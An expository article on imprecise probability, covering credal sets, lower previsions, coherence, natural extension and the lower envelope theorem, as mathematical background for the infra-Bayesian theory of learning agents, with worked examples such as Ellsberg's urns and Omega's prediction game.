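# Imprecise probability and credal sets as background for infra-Bayesianism

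## Why describe a belief by a set of probabilities?

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory and statistics that represents a belief by a set of probability distributions. Ordinary Bayesian theory uses a single distribution, the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. Statisticians, philosophers and economists developed the set-based theory because they doubted that evidence always justifies one exact number for every event. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built on it to develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents in a world too complicated for any of the agents' hypotheses to describe in full.

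### Two urns

The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). The leading account of rational choice at the time was Leonard Savage's. His axioms imply that a person acts as if she held one probability distribution and maximised expected utility under it. Ellsberg described choices in which thoughtful people deliberately and systematically violate those axioms. Savage himself made such choices when Ellsberg gave him the problem.

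Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets the example out with prices. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball from each, and four bets are on offer, each with a prize of $100:

- Bet A wins if the ball from urn I is red.
- Bet B wins if the ball from urn I is black.
- Bet C wins if the ball from urn II is red.
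- Bet D wins if the ball from urn II is black.

People usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they put a higher price on A or B than on C or D.

No prior produces these prices. Suppose a person values money linearly and gives probability q to drawing red from some urn. A bet on red is then worth 100q dollars to her and a bet on black 100(1 − q), so the two prices add up to $100. This holds for each urn, whatever q she chooses for it. The lower of the prices of A and B is therefore at most $50, and the higher of the prices of C and D is at least $50, so A and B cannot both be worth more than both C and D. The argument does not assume that red and black are equally likely in urn II. Putting a prior over the urn's possible contents does not help either. If she thinks all 101 possible numbers of red balls are equally likely, her probability of red is 1/2, and she should price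 bets on urn II exactly like bets on urn I.

The prices make sense if an interval replaces the single probability. Let the probability of red from urn II lie anywhere between 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t, and let the person value each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that interval. Bet C has its lowest expected payoff when red is least probable, so it is worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars. Bet D has its lowest when red is most probable, so it is worth 100(1 − (1/2 + t)) dollars, which is the same amount. With t = 0.1, both are worth $40. For urn I the interval shrinks to the point 1/2, so A and B are each worth $50. Someone who holds both C and D is sure of $100, so the pair is worth $100 even though each bet alone is worth $40. The separate prices add up to less than $100 because the urn composition that is worst for one bet is best for the other.

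The urn does not determine t. If we allowed every mix that fits its description, from no red balls to 100, t would be 1/2 and both bets would be worthless, yet almost everyone would pay a dollar for bet C. A moderate t has to come from the person's own caution or from her background judgement about how people fill urns. Ellsberg thought that people in this position act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without really expecting the worst.

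The example is good but not conclusive evidence about how people behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments reproduce the pattern, but some more recent ones suggest that it is rarer than people had thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a rival explanation. In ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage, and subjects may suspect the same in the laboratory. A model with precise probabilities and an opponent who can manipulate the odds yields the same choices.

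The philosopher Mark Kaplan gives an argument for sets that does not depend on what most people do. He holds that a person with little evidence who adopts an exact probability for every hypothesis fails to give the evidence its due. He also distinguishes indifference from indecision. If someone is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one of them is enough to make her prefer it, but if she is undecided, it may not be. The person with t = 0.1 will pay at most $40 for bet C and, by the same caution, will not sell it for less than $60. If she has the bet, she will refuse $50 for it, and raising the offer to $51 will not change her decision.

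### Credal sets and lower expectations

The urn has two outcomes, and an interval is enough to describe a belief about them. The general theory needs a few definitions. A **gamble** is a bounded function that gives the payoff of a bet in each possible state. A **credal set** is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. For a credal set K and a gamble f, the **lower expectation** and the **upper expectation** are

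L(f) = the minimum of E_p[f] over all p in K,

U(f) = the maximum of E_p[f] over all p in K,

where E_p[f] is the ordinary expected value of f under the distribution p. Each determines the other, since U(f) = −L(−f): to sell a gamble is to buy its negative. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, explains the two numbers as prices. The lower expectation is the most a person will pay for the gamble and the upper expectation is the least she will accept for it. Between them she has no obligation to trade. A Bayesian is someone whose two prices always coincide.

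**Knightian uncertainty** is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single distribution. A credal set with one member represents no Knightian uncertainty. The **vacuous** credal set is the other extreme. It contains every distribution, so its lower expectation for any gamble is the gamble's worst payoff. Most useful sets lie in between and combine some statistical knowledge with some ignorance.

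With three outcomes, one can draw a credal set. Wheeler uses the example of a tossed soup can, which may land topside up, on its side or topside down. Every distribution over the three outcomes is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one outcome, the centre is the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the vacuous set is the whole triangle. Suppose a person judges the probability of topside up to be between 0.15 and 0.50, of side between 0.25 and 0.60, and of topside down between 0.15 and 0.50. Each of the six bounds is a straight line parallel to one edge of the triangle, and the points within all six bounds form a hexagon around the centre. The table lists the hexagon's corners, in order around the edge, with the expected value at each of a gamble that wins $100 if the can lands on its side and loses $100 if it lands topside down.

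| Corner | Topside up | Side | Topside down | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | $20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | $45 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | $35 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −$15 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −$25 |

Expected value is linear across the triangle, so its minimum and maximum over the hexagon occur at corners. The lower expectation is −$25 and the upper expectation is $45. This person would have to be paid at least $25 to take the gamble, and she would ask $45 to sell it.

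In Ellsberg's second example, the credal set is a line segment across the triangle of distributions. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The distributions compatible with this description give red, blue and yellow the probabilities (1/3, b, 2/3 − b), with b anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A $1 bet on red has lower expectation 1/3, and a $1 bet on blue has lower expectation 0. If both bets also pay on yellow, the order reverses, because "red or yellow" still has lower expectation 1/3 while "blue or yellow" has 2/3. Many people choose this way, preferring red to blue but "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution allows both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite.

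The set as a whole represents the person's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the belief belongs to the whole committee. The set is not a list of candidates for a true but hidden prior. As Katie Steele observed, and the encyclopedia repeats, the urn example rules that out. If the person had a hidden prior, her choices would maximise expected value under it, but no prior fits them.

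Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not change the lower expectation of any gamble. Suppose an informant says that urn II holds either 25 red balls or 75, which gives a set of two distributions. Kosoy shows why we can add every weighted average of the two without changing any lower expectation. A gamble's expected value under an average of two distributions is the same average of its two expected values, so it cannot fall below the smaller of them. The two-point set and the full interval from 1/4 to 3/4 therefore give every bet the same lower expectation. Adding a set's boundary also leaves lower expectations unchanged, and it ensures that some member attains the lowest value, where before the members might only have come arbitrarily close to it.

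Replacing a set of probabilities with its closed convex hull makes no difference as long as only lower expectations matter. It can make a difference under Isaac Levi's rule, which permits an option if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best available. Suppose the choice is between a $100 bet on red, a $100 bet on black and a sure $60, and the set contains only two probabilities for red, 1/4 and 3/4. The bet on black is worth $75 at 1/4, and the bet on red is worth $75 at 3/4, so Levi's rule does not permit the sure $60. The convex hull is the full interval from 1/4 to 3/4, which includes 1/2. At 1/2 each bet is worth only $50, so the rule now permits the sure $60. Infra-Bayesian work mostly follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the greatest lower expectation, and under that rule using the closed convex hull does not change the choice.

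### Origins

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from an unmeasurable kind that numerical probabilities do not fit. Ellsberg began his paper with the widespread doubt that this distinction affects behaviour, and he used the urns to answer it. In the same year as Ellsberg's paper, the statistician C. A. B. Smith extended Bayesian betting by letting a bettor name separate prices for buying and selling. Peter Williams reached the same extension independently in the 1970s. Arthur Dempster derived upper and lower probabilities in 1967 from evidence that points to a set of states without singling out one of them. From 1964 onwards, Peter Huber, who worked in robust statistics, asked how well a procedure performs if the true distribution is only close to the assumed one, so he had to reason about a whole neighbourhood of distributions at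 once. Levi, a philosopher, named credal sets and made them central to the epistemology he set out in a 1980 book. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined these ideas into a general theory, in which a lower expectation is called a "lower prevision".

### A world outside the hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism uses the same sets for a different reason. The Alignment Forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page describes it as an approach to epistemology, decision theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) that builds on imprecise probability to deal with priors that leave out the truth. A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and puts a prior over them. **Realizability** is the assumption that the true environment is one of these hypotheses. If it is, and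 the prior gives it any positive weight, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions converge to the truth about what will happen under the course of action it follows, but this guarantee doesn't hold without realizability.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post, illustrates the failure with a coin. The learner assumes independent flips with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best this class of hypotheses can offer. Suppose instead that the coin shows one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of four heads, the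 learner has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as eight tails begin. After those eight tails, it gives heads a probability of 6/17, just as sixteen heads begin. The forecast swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop coming up.

One could repair this learner by adding the doubling pattern to its hypotheses, but infra-Bayesians claim that no such repair works for the real world. An agent cannot compute with a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and modeling a world that contains the agent and others equally complex takes more than that. Kosoy said in an interview with Filan (2021) that because all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are computationally simple, the agent is wrongly certain that the world is too.

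A commenter on the post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links, and the learner knows that it is one of two functions. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can ask for the value on a network of n points in which every pair is linked, and can tell from the answer, n or 1, which function it faces. Kosoy granted the example but thought it contrived. She finds it implausible that a class of hypotheses could be one that people can write down in practice and a machine can feasibly learn, and also contain an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, but the objection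 does little to weaken it.

A credal set lets a hypothesis be incomplete without being false. For example, a hypothesis can state that every even-numbered coin flip lands heads and leave the odd-numbered flips entirely open. If the even flips do land heads, its credal set contains the true distribution, however complicated the odd flips are. Kosoy gives a more practical example, in which an algorithm controls the traffic lights of a small city. One road leads from a residential district to the beach, another leads from the same district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is stable, but the split between beach and cinema shifts with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis fixes two averages, the traffic on the crossing road and the total number of leisure trips, and its credal set contains every distribution with those averages.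 The algorithm therefore has to learn only two numbers and doesn't need to model the split. However, someone has to know beforehand that the total is stable. A partial hypothesis is useful only if it is true and informative enough to act on, and the definition of a credal set doesn't guarantee that an agent will have such a hypothesis.

The difficulty is greater when other agents are involved. In a thought experiment from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, there are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask. The player may answer or decline. A correct answer earns $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian, believes that his answer has no influence on the truth. Whichever question he hears, he must then think that one of the two answers has at least an even chance of being right, so he expects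 to gain at least five cents and plays. But Omega has predicted his answer to each question and asks one that he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only when both answers would have been right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round (1.10 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = −0.475). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her credal set includes the distribution under which Omega chooses against her, so every pair of answers has a negative lower expectation, and she declines.

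The example depends on Omega foreseeing all of Bob's answers. If Bob chose them by a private coin toss, he would be right half the time and would earn his five cents. If Omega can foresee the toss too, Bob cannot fix the problem by modelling Omega exactly, because a perfect model of Omega would have to contain a perfect model of Bob.

The general objects of infra-Bayesian theory are infradistributions, which, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry, generalise credal sets in the way that credal sets generalise single distributions. Much of the theory does not need this generality. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that includes the introductory post, develops its account of hypotheses, regret and learnability using only credal sets, and introduces more general objects in its fifth part.

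## What makes lower prices for bets coherent?

Peter Walley's theory starts from the prices a person names for gambles, instead of deriving them from an interval of probabilities as in the urn example, and gives tests of whether those prices fit together. A **lower prevision** is a function L that assigns to each gamble f in some collection the highest price she will pay for f. The upper prevision U gives her lowest selling price. The rule U(f) = −L(−f) still holds. For a bet that pays 1 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise, it becomes U(A) = 1 − L(not-A). Someone who will pay up to 0.5 for a bet on not-A should therefore be willing to sell a bet on A for anything above 0.5.

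In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda treats the "highest price" L(f) as a commitment to buy f at every price below L(f). The theory leaves open whether the person buys at exactly L(f). Miranda then makes three assumptions about which transactions the person accepts. The person refuses any transaction that loses in every state. If she accepts a transaction, she also accepts any other that pays more in every state. If she accepts several transactions, she also accepts any sum of them, with each multiplied by a positive number.

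### Avoiding sure loss

Suppose a bettor will pay up to 0.6 for a bet on A and up to 0.5 for a bet on not-A. If she buys both at those prices, she spends 1.1, and exactly one of them pays 1, so she loses 0.1 whatever happens. If she pays 0.01 less than her limit for each bet, she still loses 0.08.

Her prices **avoid sure loss** if no package of purchases has this defect. Formally, for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ that she has priced and any nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ,

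sup over ω of Σ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Here ω ranges over the possible states, and sup means the least upper bound, which is the maximum when there are finitely many states. Each bracket is the net gain from buying one gamble at its limit price. In the example the sum is −0.1 in both states, so the condition fails. De Cooman's *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models and their behavioural interpretation* shows that, for an event and its complement, the condition reduces to L(A) + L(not-A) ≤ 1. This is the same as L(A) ≤ U(A), which means she must not pay more for a bet than she would sell it for.

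Walley's theory allows the two prices to add up to less than 1, which the classical Dutch book argument rules out. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.) In Bruno de Finetti's version of that argument, the best known, each person names a single price for a gamble. As Wheeler explains, an opponent could then make her buy or sell at that price, as he chose. Under this rule, someone who prices the two bets on urn II at 0.4 each is sure to lose 0.2, because the opponent buys both for 0.8 and collects 1. If she may name a separate selling price of 0.6 for each bet, the opponent has to pay 1.2 to collect 1. Avoiding a sure loss therefore requires her prices to behave like ordinary probabilities only if she must buy and sell at the same price.

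### Coherence

Prices can avoid sure loss and still conflict. Let A and B be events that cannot both occur, and suppose she will pay at most 0.3 for a bet on A, 0.3 for a bet on B and 0.5 for a bet on "A or B". The table shows her net gain from several purchases.

| Purchase | A occurs | B occurs | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| B for 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
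| Both of these | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| "A or B" for 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "A or B" for 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

No package of these bets loses in every state. If A and B each have probability 0.3 and "neither" has probability 0.4, the separate bets on A and B have an expected gain of zero at her prices, and the bet on "A or B" has an expected gain of 0.1. Any package of these bets therefore has an expected gain of at least zero, while a package that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain.

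But buying A and B separately has exactly the same result as buying "A or B" for 0.6. She is already willing to pay 0.6 for the third bet, so 0.5 cannot be her highest price for it. **Coherence** rules this out by requiring that no combination of accepted purchases can raise a price she has named. For any priced gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ and any nonnegative multipliers,

sup over ω of { Σ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − λ₀[f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0,

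where the sum runs from 1 to n. With f₀ as the bet on "A or B" and every multiplier equal to 1, the expression is (−0.6) − (−0.5) = −0.1 in every state. Setting λ₀ to zero gives back the condition for avoiding sure loss, so coherent prices always avoid sure loss.

An opponent can't exploit this incoherence directly, because to lock in her loss of 0.1 he would have to buy the bet on "A or B" from her for 0.5, and she has only offered to buy it at that price. De Cooman therefore distinguishes prices that incur a sure loss, which harm the person who names them, from prices that are only incoherent, where she has overlooked a consequence of her own commitments.

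### Natural extension

The **natural extension** E works out those consequences. For any gamble f, priced or not, it gives the highest price that her existing prices already commit her to:

E(f) is the supremum of all μ for which some priced gambles fᵢ and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ satisfy f(ω) − μ ≥ Σ λᵢ[fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] in every state ω.

She accepts the package on the right-hand side, and buying f at price μ does at least as well in every state, so she should accept that too. For "A or B", the bets on A and B with multipliers of 1 give μ = 0.6. No higher price follows, because under the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) none of her purchases is unfavourable and "A or B" has a probability of exactly 0.6. Natural extension therefore raises the third price from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves the first two unchanged.

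The result depends on A and B being disjoint. If any combination of A and B is possible, de Cooman shows that natural extension gives "A or B" the larger of the two prices. If both prices are 0.3, the implied price for "A or B" is also 0.3, because A and B might always occur together. The implied price for "A and B" is L(A) + L(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

The same method prices gambles with more than two payoffs. In Miranda's example, Jack, a television contestant, will draw a ball from an urn of green, red and black balls. He has named the highest prices he would pay for two of the gambles below, and the host then offers him the third.

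| Gamble | Green | Red | Black | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €10,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Second | €0 | €5,000 | €9,000 | €4,000 |
| Third | €2,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 | none named |

One fifth of the second gamble, bought at one fifth of its price, yields −€800, €200 or €1,000. The third gamble, bought for €2,800, yields −€800, €200 or €1,200, so it is never worse. Jack's two prices therefore commit him to paying up to €2,800 for the third gamble, and Miranda finds that they don't commit him to paying more.

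If the original prices incur a sure loss, the formula gives every gamble an infinite price. With prices of 0.6 and 0.5 for A and not-A, she accepts any number of copies of a package that loses 0.1 for certain. Whatever she pays for a gamble, enough copies of that package would lose her more, so the formula counts every price as acceptable. Contradictory premises have the same effect in logic, where anything follows from them. In de Cooman's account, avoiding sure loss corresponds to consistency, and natural extension corresponds to deriving all the consequences of a set of premises.

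### Three axioms

Coherence is easier to check when the priced gambles form a linear space, which means that sums of them and multiples by any real number also have prices. L is then coherent if and only if, for all gambles f and g and every λ > 0,

1. L(f) ≥ inf f, where inf f is the worst payoff of f (or the limit of its payoffs from below);
2. L(λf) = λL(f), called positive homogeneity;
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), called superadditivity.

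Both worked cases follow from these axioms. Superadditivity alone requires a price of at least 0.3 + 0.3 for "A or B". The bets on A and not-A add up to a sure payment of 1, so superadditivity also gives L(A) + L(not-A) ≤ L(1). The first axiom makes L(1) at least 1 and L(−1) at least −1. If L(1) were higher than 1, L(1) + L(−1) would exceed zero, but superadditivity limits that sum to L(0), which is 0 by homogeneity. L(1) is therefore exactly 1, and the prices 0.6 and 0.5 are incoherent because they add up to 1.1.

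If superadditivity holds with equality throughout, L is an ordinary expected value. A lower expectation over a credal set always satisfies the three axioms, since the minimum of a sum is never less than the sum of the minima. Conversely, every coherent lower prevision is the lower expectation of some credal set, which is the central theorem of the subject.

The three axioms are easy to satisfy. A person who values every gamble at its worst payoff satisfies them, however much evidence she ignores. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, compares them to the axioms of probability, which do not determine the probability of rain. Walley granted, as Miranda reports, that coherence may be too weak to capture everything rational about probabilistic reasoning, but he defended it as a necessary condition.

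### Desirable gambles

Instead of setting prices, one can list the gambles a person accepts. In de Cooman's version, a set D of **desirable gambles** is coherent if it contains every gamble that can win and cannot lose, leaves out the gamble that always pays zero, and contains all sums and positive multiples of its members, so D is a convex cone. The person's lower price for f is then the least upper bound of the μ for which f − μ is in D. In *Lower previsions*, Miranda and de Cooman regard desirability as an excellent foundation for the theory, but they use prices because few experts in probability would recognise the language of desirable gambles.

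Sets of desirable gambles can record preferences that prices and credal sets omit. Suppose Ann and Beth are both certain that a ball is red, though it might conceivably be green or blue. Each accepts any gamble that wins on red and refuses any that loses on red. They differ on gambles that pay nothing on red. Ann accepts such a gamble f if 0.6f(green) + 0.4f(blue) is positive, and Beth accepts it if 0.4f(green) + 0.6f(blue) is positive. Both give every gamble f the price f(red), so they have the same credal set, which contains only the distribution that gives red probability 1. Yet Ann will accept a bet that wins 1 on green and loses 1 on blue, and Beth will accept only the opposite bet.

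The difference matters if the ball turns out not to be red. Ann's set of desirable gambles then gives a price of 0.6 for a bet on green, and Beth's gives 0.4. Bayes' rule gives no price, because applied to their common distribution it would divide zero by zero. This is the main reason that, as Wheeler reports, recent textbooks start from desirable gambles.

### Money, stakes and packages

Critics of the betting argument object to the assumption that acceptable bets remain acceptable when multiplied or added together. Multiplying is plainly a problem when the bets are for money. A person might happily risk $10 on a coin toss to win $11 but refuse to risk $100,000 to win $110,000. Under homogeneity, the assumption about multiplying, accepting the first bet commits them to accepting the second. The standard form of a bet in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has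 homogeneity built in, because a bet that pays S costs qS, which keeps the price proportional to the stake.

The usual reply is to measure payoffs in units of utility, or to keep the stakes small compared with the person's wealth. For this reason, Miranda gives Jack €50,000 before the game begins. Wheeler adds that a version of the theory with discounted utility can relax the scaling axiom. These replies restrict when the theory applies to sums of money but don't change its mathematics.

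Adding bets is harder to defend, because the difficulty remains even when payoffs are utilities. Someone who has just bought a bet on A for 0.6 can see that also buying a bet on not-A for 0.5 would guarantee a loss, so she can decline it. She may have meant each price to apply only when that bet is offered alone. A defender can reply that she still values the same thing in two ways, since the two bets together pay 1 for certain and her prices for them add up to 1.1. But this reply assumes that a package is worth at least the sum of its parts, which is superadditivity, the property the argument was supposed to establish.

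Suppose a person already values her total holdings by their lower expectation L. If she holds h and is offered a bet f with L(f) ≥ 0, then L(h + f) ≥ L(h) + L(f) ≥ L(h), so accepting f never lowers the value of her holdings. This shows that the theory is self-consistent, but it gives someone who values her holdings differently no reason to adopt it. The betting argument is therefore more persuasive as an account of what a person's prices commit her to, once she lets others combine bets at those prices, than as a proof that every rational person must have coherent prices.

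Philosophers have similar doubts about the argument for precise probabilities. Schwarz, who tried to reconstruct it, knew of no satisfactory statement of it. Bradley criticises Dutch book arguments in his thesis but still prefers sets of probabilities, so one can accept the model without this defence. Wheeler puts less weight on the threat of loss and treats the axioms as rules for building a model. A person enters a few judgements, finds out whether they are consistent and what follows from them, and withdraws any she can't keep.

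### The betting argument in infra-Bayesian work

Infra-Bayesian work uses the mathematics of lower expectations but hardly relies on the betting argument. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the founding post by Appel and Kosoy under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, instead sets three requirements. An agent's updates should keep it faithful to its earlier plans, hypotheses that never differ in their effect on behaviour should count as one, and the theory should handle environments that respond to the agent's policy. The post justifies worst-case values by the guarantee that a policy's expected utility is at least its worst-case value if the true environment is in the set. Payoffs are already utilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the objection about money does not arise.

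*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls Omega's game with Bob a Dutch book, but Bob does not suffer a sure loss in Walley's sense, since he wins some rounds. His prices are coherent because his beliefs form a single probability distribution. His mistake is in what he believes about Omega, and comparing his prices with one another would never reveal it.

Some infradistributions would even fail Walley's tests if one read their values as prices. They are built from a-measures, each of which is a nonnegative measure paired with a nonnegative constant and values a function by its integral plus the constant. For a coin toss, let one a-measure put a measure of 2 on heads and have the constant 0, and let another have zero measure and the constant 1. The smaller of their two values for a function f is

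h(f) = min(2f(heads), 1).

This h gives 0 to a sure 0 and 1 to a sure 1, as an infradistribution must, but it also gives 1 to a sure 1/2. If h were a buying price, the agent would pay a dollar for a certain fifty cents. Diffractor and Vanessa instead use the constant to track the expected utility from courses of events that the agent's observations have ruled out. If every constant is zero and every measure is a probability distribution, h is an ordinary lower expectation and satisfies all three axioms.

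## How does a lower expectation determine a convex set of probabilities?

Minimising over a credal set gives a lower expectation for every gamble. Conversely, by the **lower envelope theorem**, if L is coherent and defined for every gamble, then it is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set. With finitely many states, the proof needs little more than the fact that a flat surface can rest on the curved graph of L at any point. With some of the axioms removed, the same proof leads first to the risk measures of mathematical finance and then to infradistributions.

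### A set with three corners

Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, and a person will pay up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for bets that pay 1 in a, b and c respectively. A distribution p is consistent with these prices if p(a) ≥ 0.2, p(b) ≥ 0.3 and p(c) ≥ 0.1. The minimums add up to 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 can be divided among the states in any way. The set of such distributions is a triangle, and at each corner one state receives all of the remaining 0.4. The table gives the expected value at each corner of the gamble (0, 1, 3), which pays nothing in a, 1 in b and 3 in c.

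| p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | Expected value of (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The lower expectation is 0.6 and the upper expectation is 1.8. For any gamble f, the free 0.4 does most harm in the state where f pays least, so

L(f) = 0.2f(a) + 0.3f(b) + 0.1f(c) + 0.4 min f.

Natural extension gives the same number without using distributions. The gamble (0, 1, 3) is one bet on b plus three bets on c, and the person will pay 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 for them. Her prices therefore commit her to paying at least 0.6, and the first row of the table shows that they don't commit her to paying more. The highest price she is committed to paying for a gamble equals the gamble's lowest expected value under the distributions her prices allow. When she has priced finitely many gambles on finitely many states, this equality is an instance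 of linear programming duality.

### The proof

Let L be a coherent lower expectation defined for every gamble on a finite set of states. Define M(L) as the set of distributions that never fall below it:

M(L) = {p : E_p[f] ≥ L(f) for every gamble f}.

Each of these inequalities keeps the distributions on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary, so M(L) is closed and convex. Proving the theorem requires showing both that minimising expectations over M(L) gives back L, and that if L came from a credal set K, then M(L) equals K.

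For the first half, choose any gamble g. Homogeneity and superadditivity together make L concave, which means that L of a weighted average of two gambles is at least the same average of their L-values. At every point of a concave graph we can lay a flat surface that touches the graph there and nowhere dips below it. For the point above g, this supplies a number p(ω) for each state such that, writing p·f for Σ p(ω)f(ω),

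L(f) ≤ L(g) + p·f − p·g for every gamble f.

Different choices of f now show what kind of numbers these are.

- With f = 2g, homogeneity gives L(g) ≤ p·g. With f = 0 it gives L(g) ≥ p·g. The two are therefore equal, and the inequality shortens to L(f) ≤ p·f.
- If f pays 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, L(f) is at least 0, so p is not negative in that state.
- Because L(1) = 1 and L(−1) = −1, the sum of the p(ω) is at least 1 and at most 1.

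So p is a probability distribution in M(L), and it gives g an expected value of L(g). Every distribution in M(L) gives g an expected value of at least L(g), so L(g) is the minimum over M(L).

For the second half, let L be the lower expectation over a credal set K. Every member of K is in M(L) by definition. Suppose q is a distribution outside K. Let r be the point of K nearest to q, and let f be the gamble that pays r(ω) − q(ω) in state ω. If f had a lower expected value under some p in K than under r, a short step from r towards p would stay inside K, because K is convex, and would come closer to q, which contradicts the choice of r. So the expected value of f under r is the lowest over K, which is L(f). It exceeds the expected value of f under q by the sum of the squares of r(ω) − q(ω), which is positive because r and q differ. The expected value of f under q is therefore less than L(f),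 so q is not in M(L).

In the three-corner example, take q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which gives b too little probability. Subtracting q from its nearest point in the triangle, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives the separating gamble f = (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The lower expectation of f over the triangle is −0.01, but its expected value under q is −0.07. Since f is 0.3 times a bet on b, minus a constant 0.1, q fails on f because it violates the price of the bet on b.

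### A few prices or all of them

The uniqueness depends on every gamble having a price. Jack, the television contestant, priced only two gambles, at €5,000 and €4,000. Miranda shows that the distributions consistent with both prices form a quadrilateral whose corners give green, red and black the probabilities (0, 1, 0), (1/5, 4/5, 0), (5/9, 0, 4/9) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). The third gamble has an expected value of €2,800 at the second corner and more at the other three, so Jack's two prices commit him to a price of €2,800 for it and nothing higher.

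Miranda then adds that the urn holds ten balls, which leaves only twelve compositions that satisfy Jack's prices. These twelve points are equivalent to the whole quadrilateral for the three gambles in the example but not for every gamble, although the survey treats them as equivalent for betting purposes. None of the twelve has more than five green balls, whereas one corner of the quadrilateral gives green a probability of 5/9. A gamble that pays €9 if the ball is not green, which Jack was not asked to price, therefore has a lower expectation of €4 over the quadrilateral and €4.50 over the twelve compositions. Knowing the number of balls is extra information that raises the price of this gamble.

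The theorem also leaves open how to interpret the set. Miranda mentions the Bayesian sensitivity analysis reading, in which one distribution is right but the person can only narrow it down to a set. The person's prices are the same under this reading as under the committee reading, so the mathematics can't be used to choose between them. Ellsberg's urns are evidence against the sensitivity analysis reading as an account of belief, but a statistician can still use it to check how far a conclusion depends on the prior.

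Miranda gives a third equivalent description, the set of gambles f with L(f) ≥ 0. This set is a closed convex cone, and M(L) consists of the distributions that give every gamble in the cone a nonnegative expected value. Ann and Beth, who were both certain that the ball was red, have the same cone. They disagree only about gambles whose lower expectation is exactly zero, which lie on the cone's boundary.

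### The general tools

Convex analysis generalizes this argument. When there are infinitely many states, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides the separating surface, although the resulting distributions may be only finitely additive. The **support function** of a set K maps each f to the maximum of E_p[f] over p in K, which is the upper expectation of f. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses worst-case expectations as the support functions of sets of models.

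The third tool is **Legendre–Fenchel conjugation**, which describes a concave function by the flat surfaces that lie above it. For each distribution p, let

α(p) = the supremum of L(f) − E_p[f] over all gambles f.

This is the most by which L ever exceeds the expected value under p. Adding it back gives

L(f) = the minimum of E_p[f] + α(p) over all distributions p.

If L is coherent, α(p) is zero when p is in M(L) and infinite otherwise. When p is in M(L), no gamble makes the difference positive, and the zero gamble makes it zero. When p is outside M(L), some gamble makes the difference positive, and by homogeneity we can make the difference as large as we like by scaling up that gamble. The formula then reduces to a minimum over M(L).

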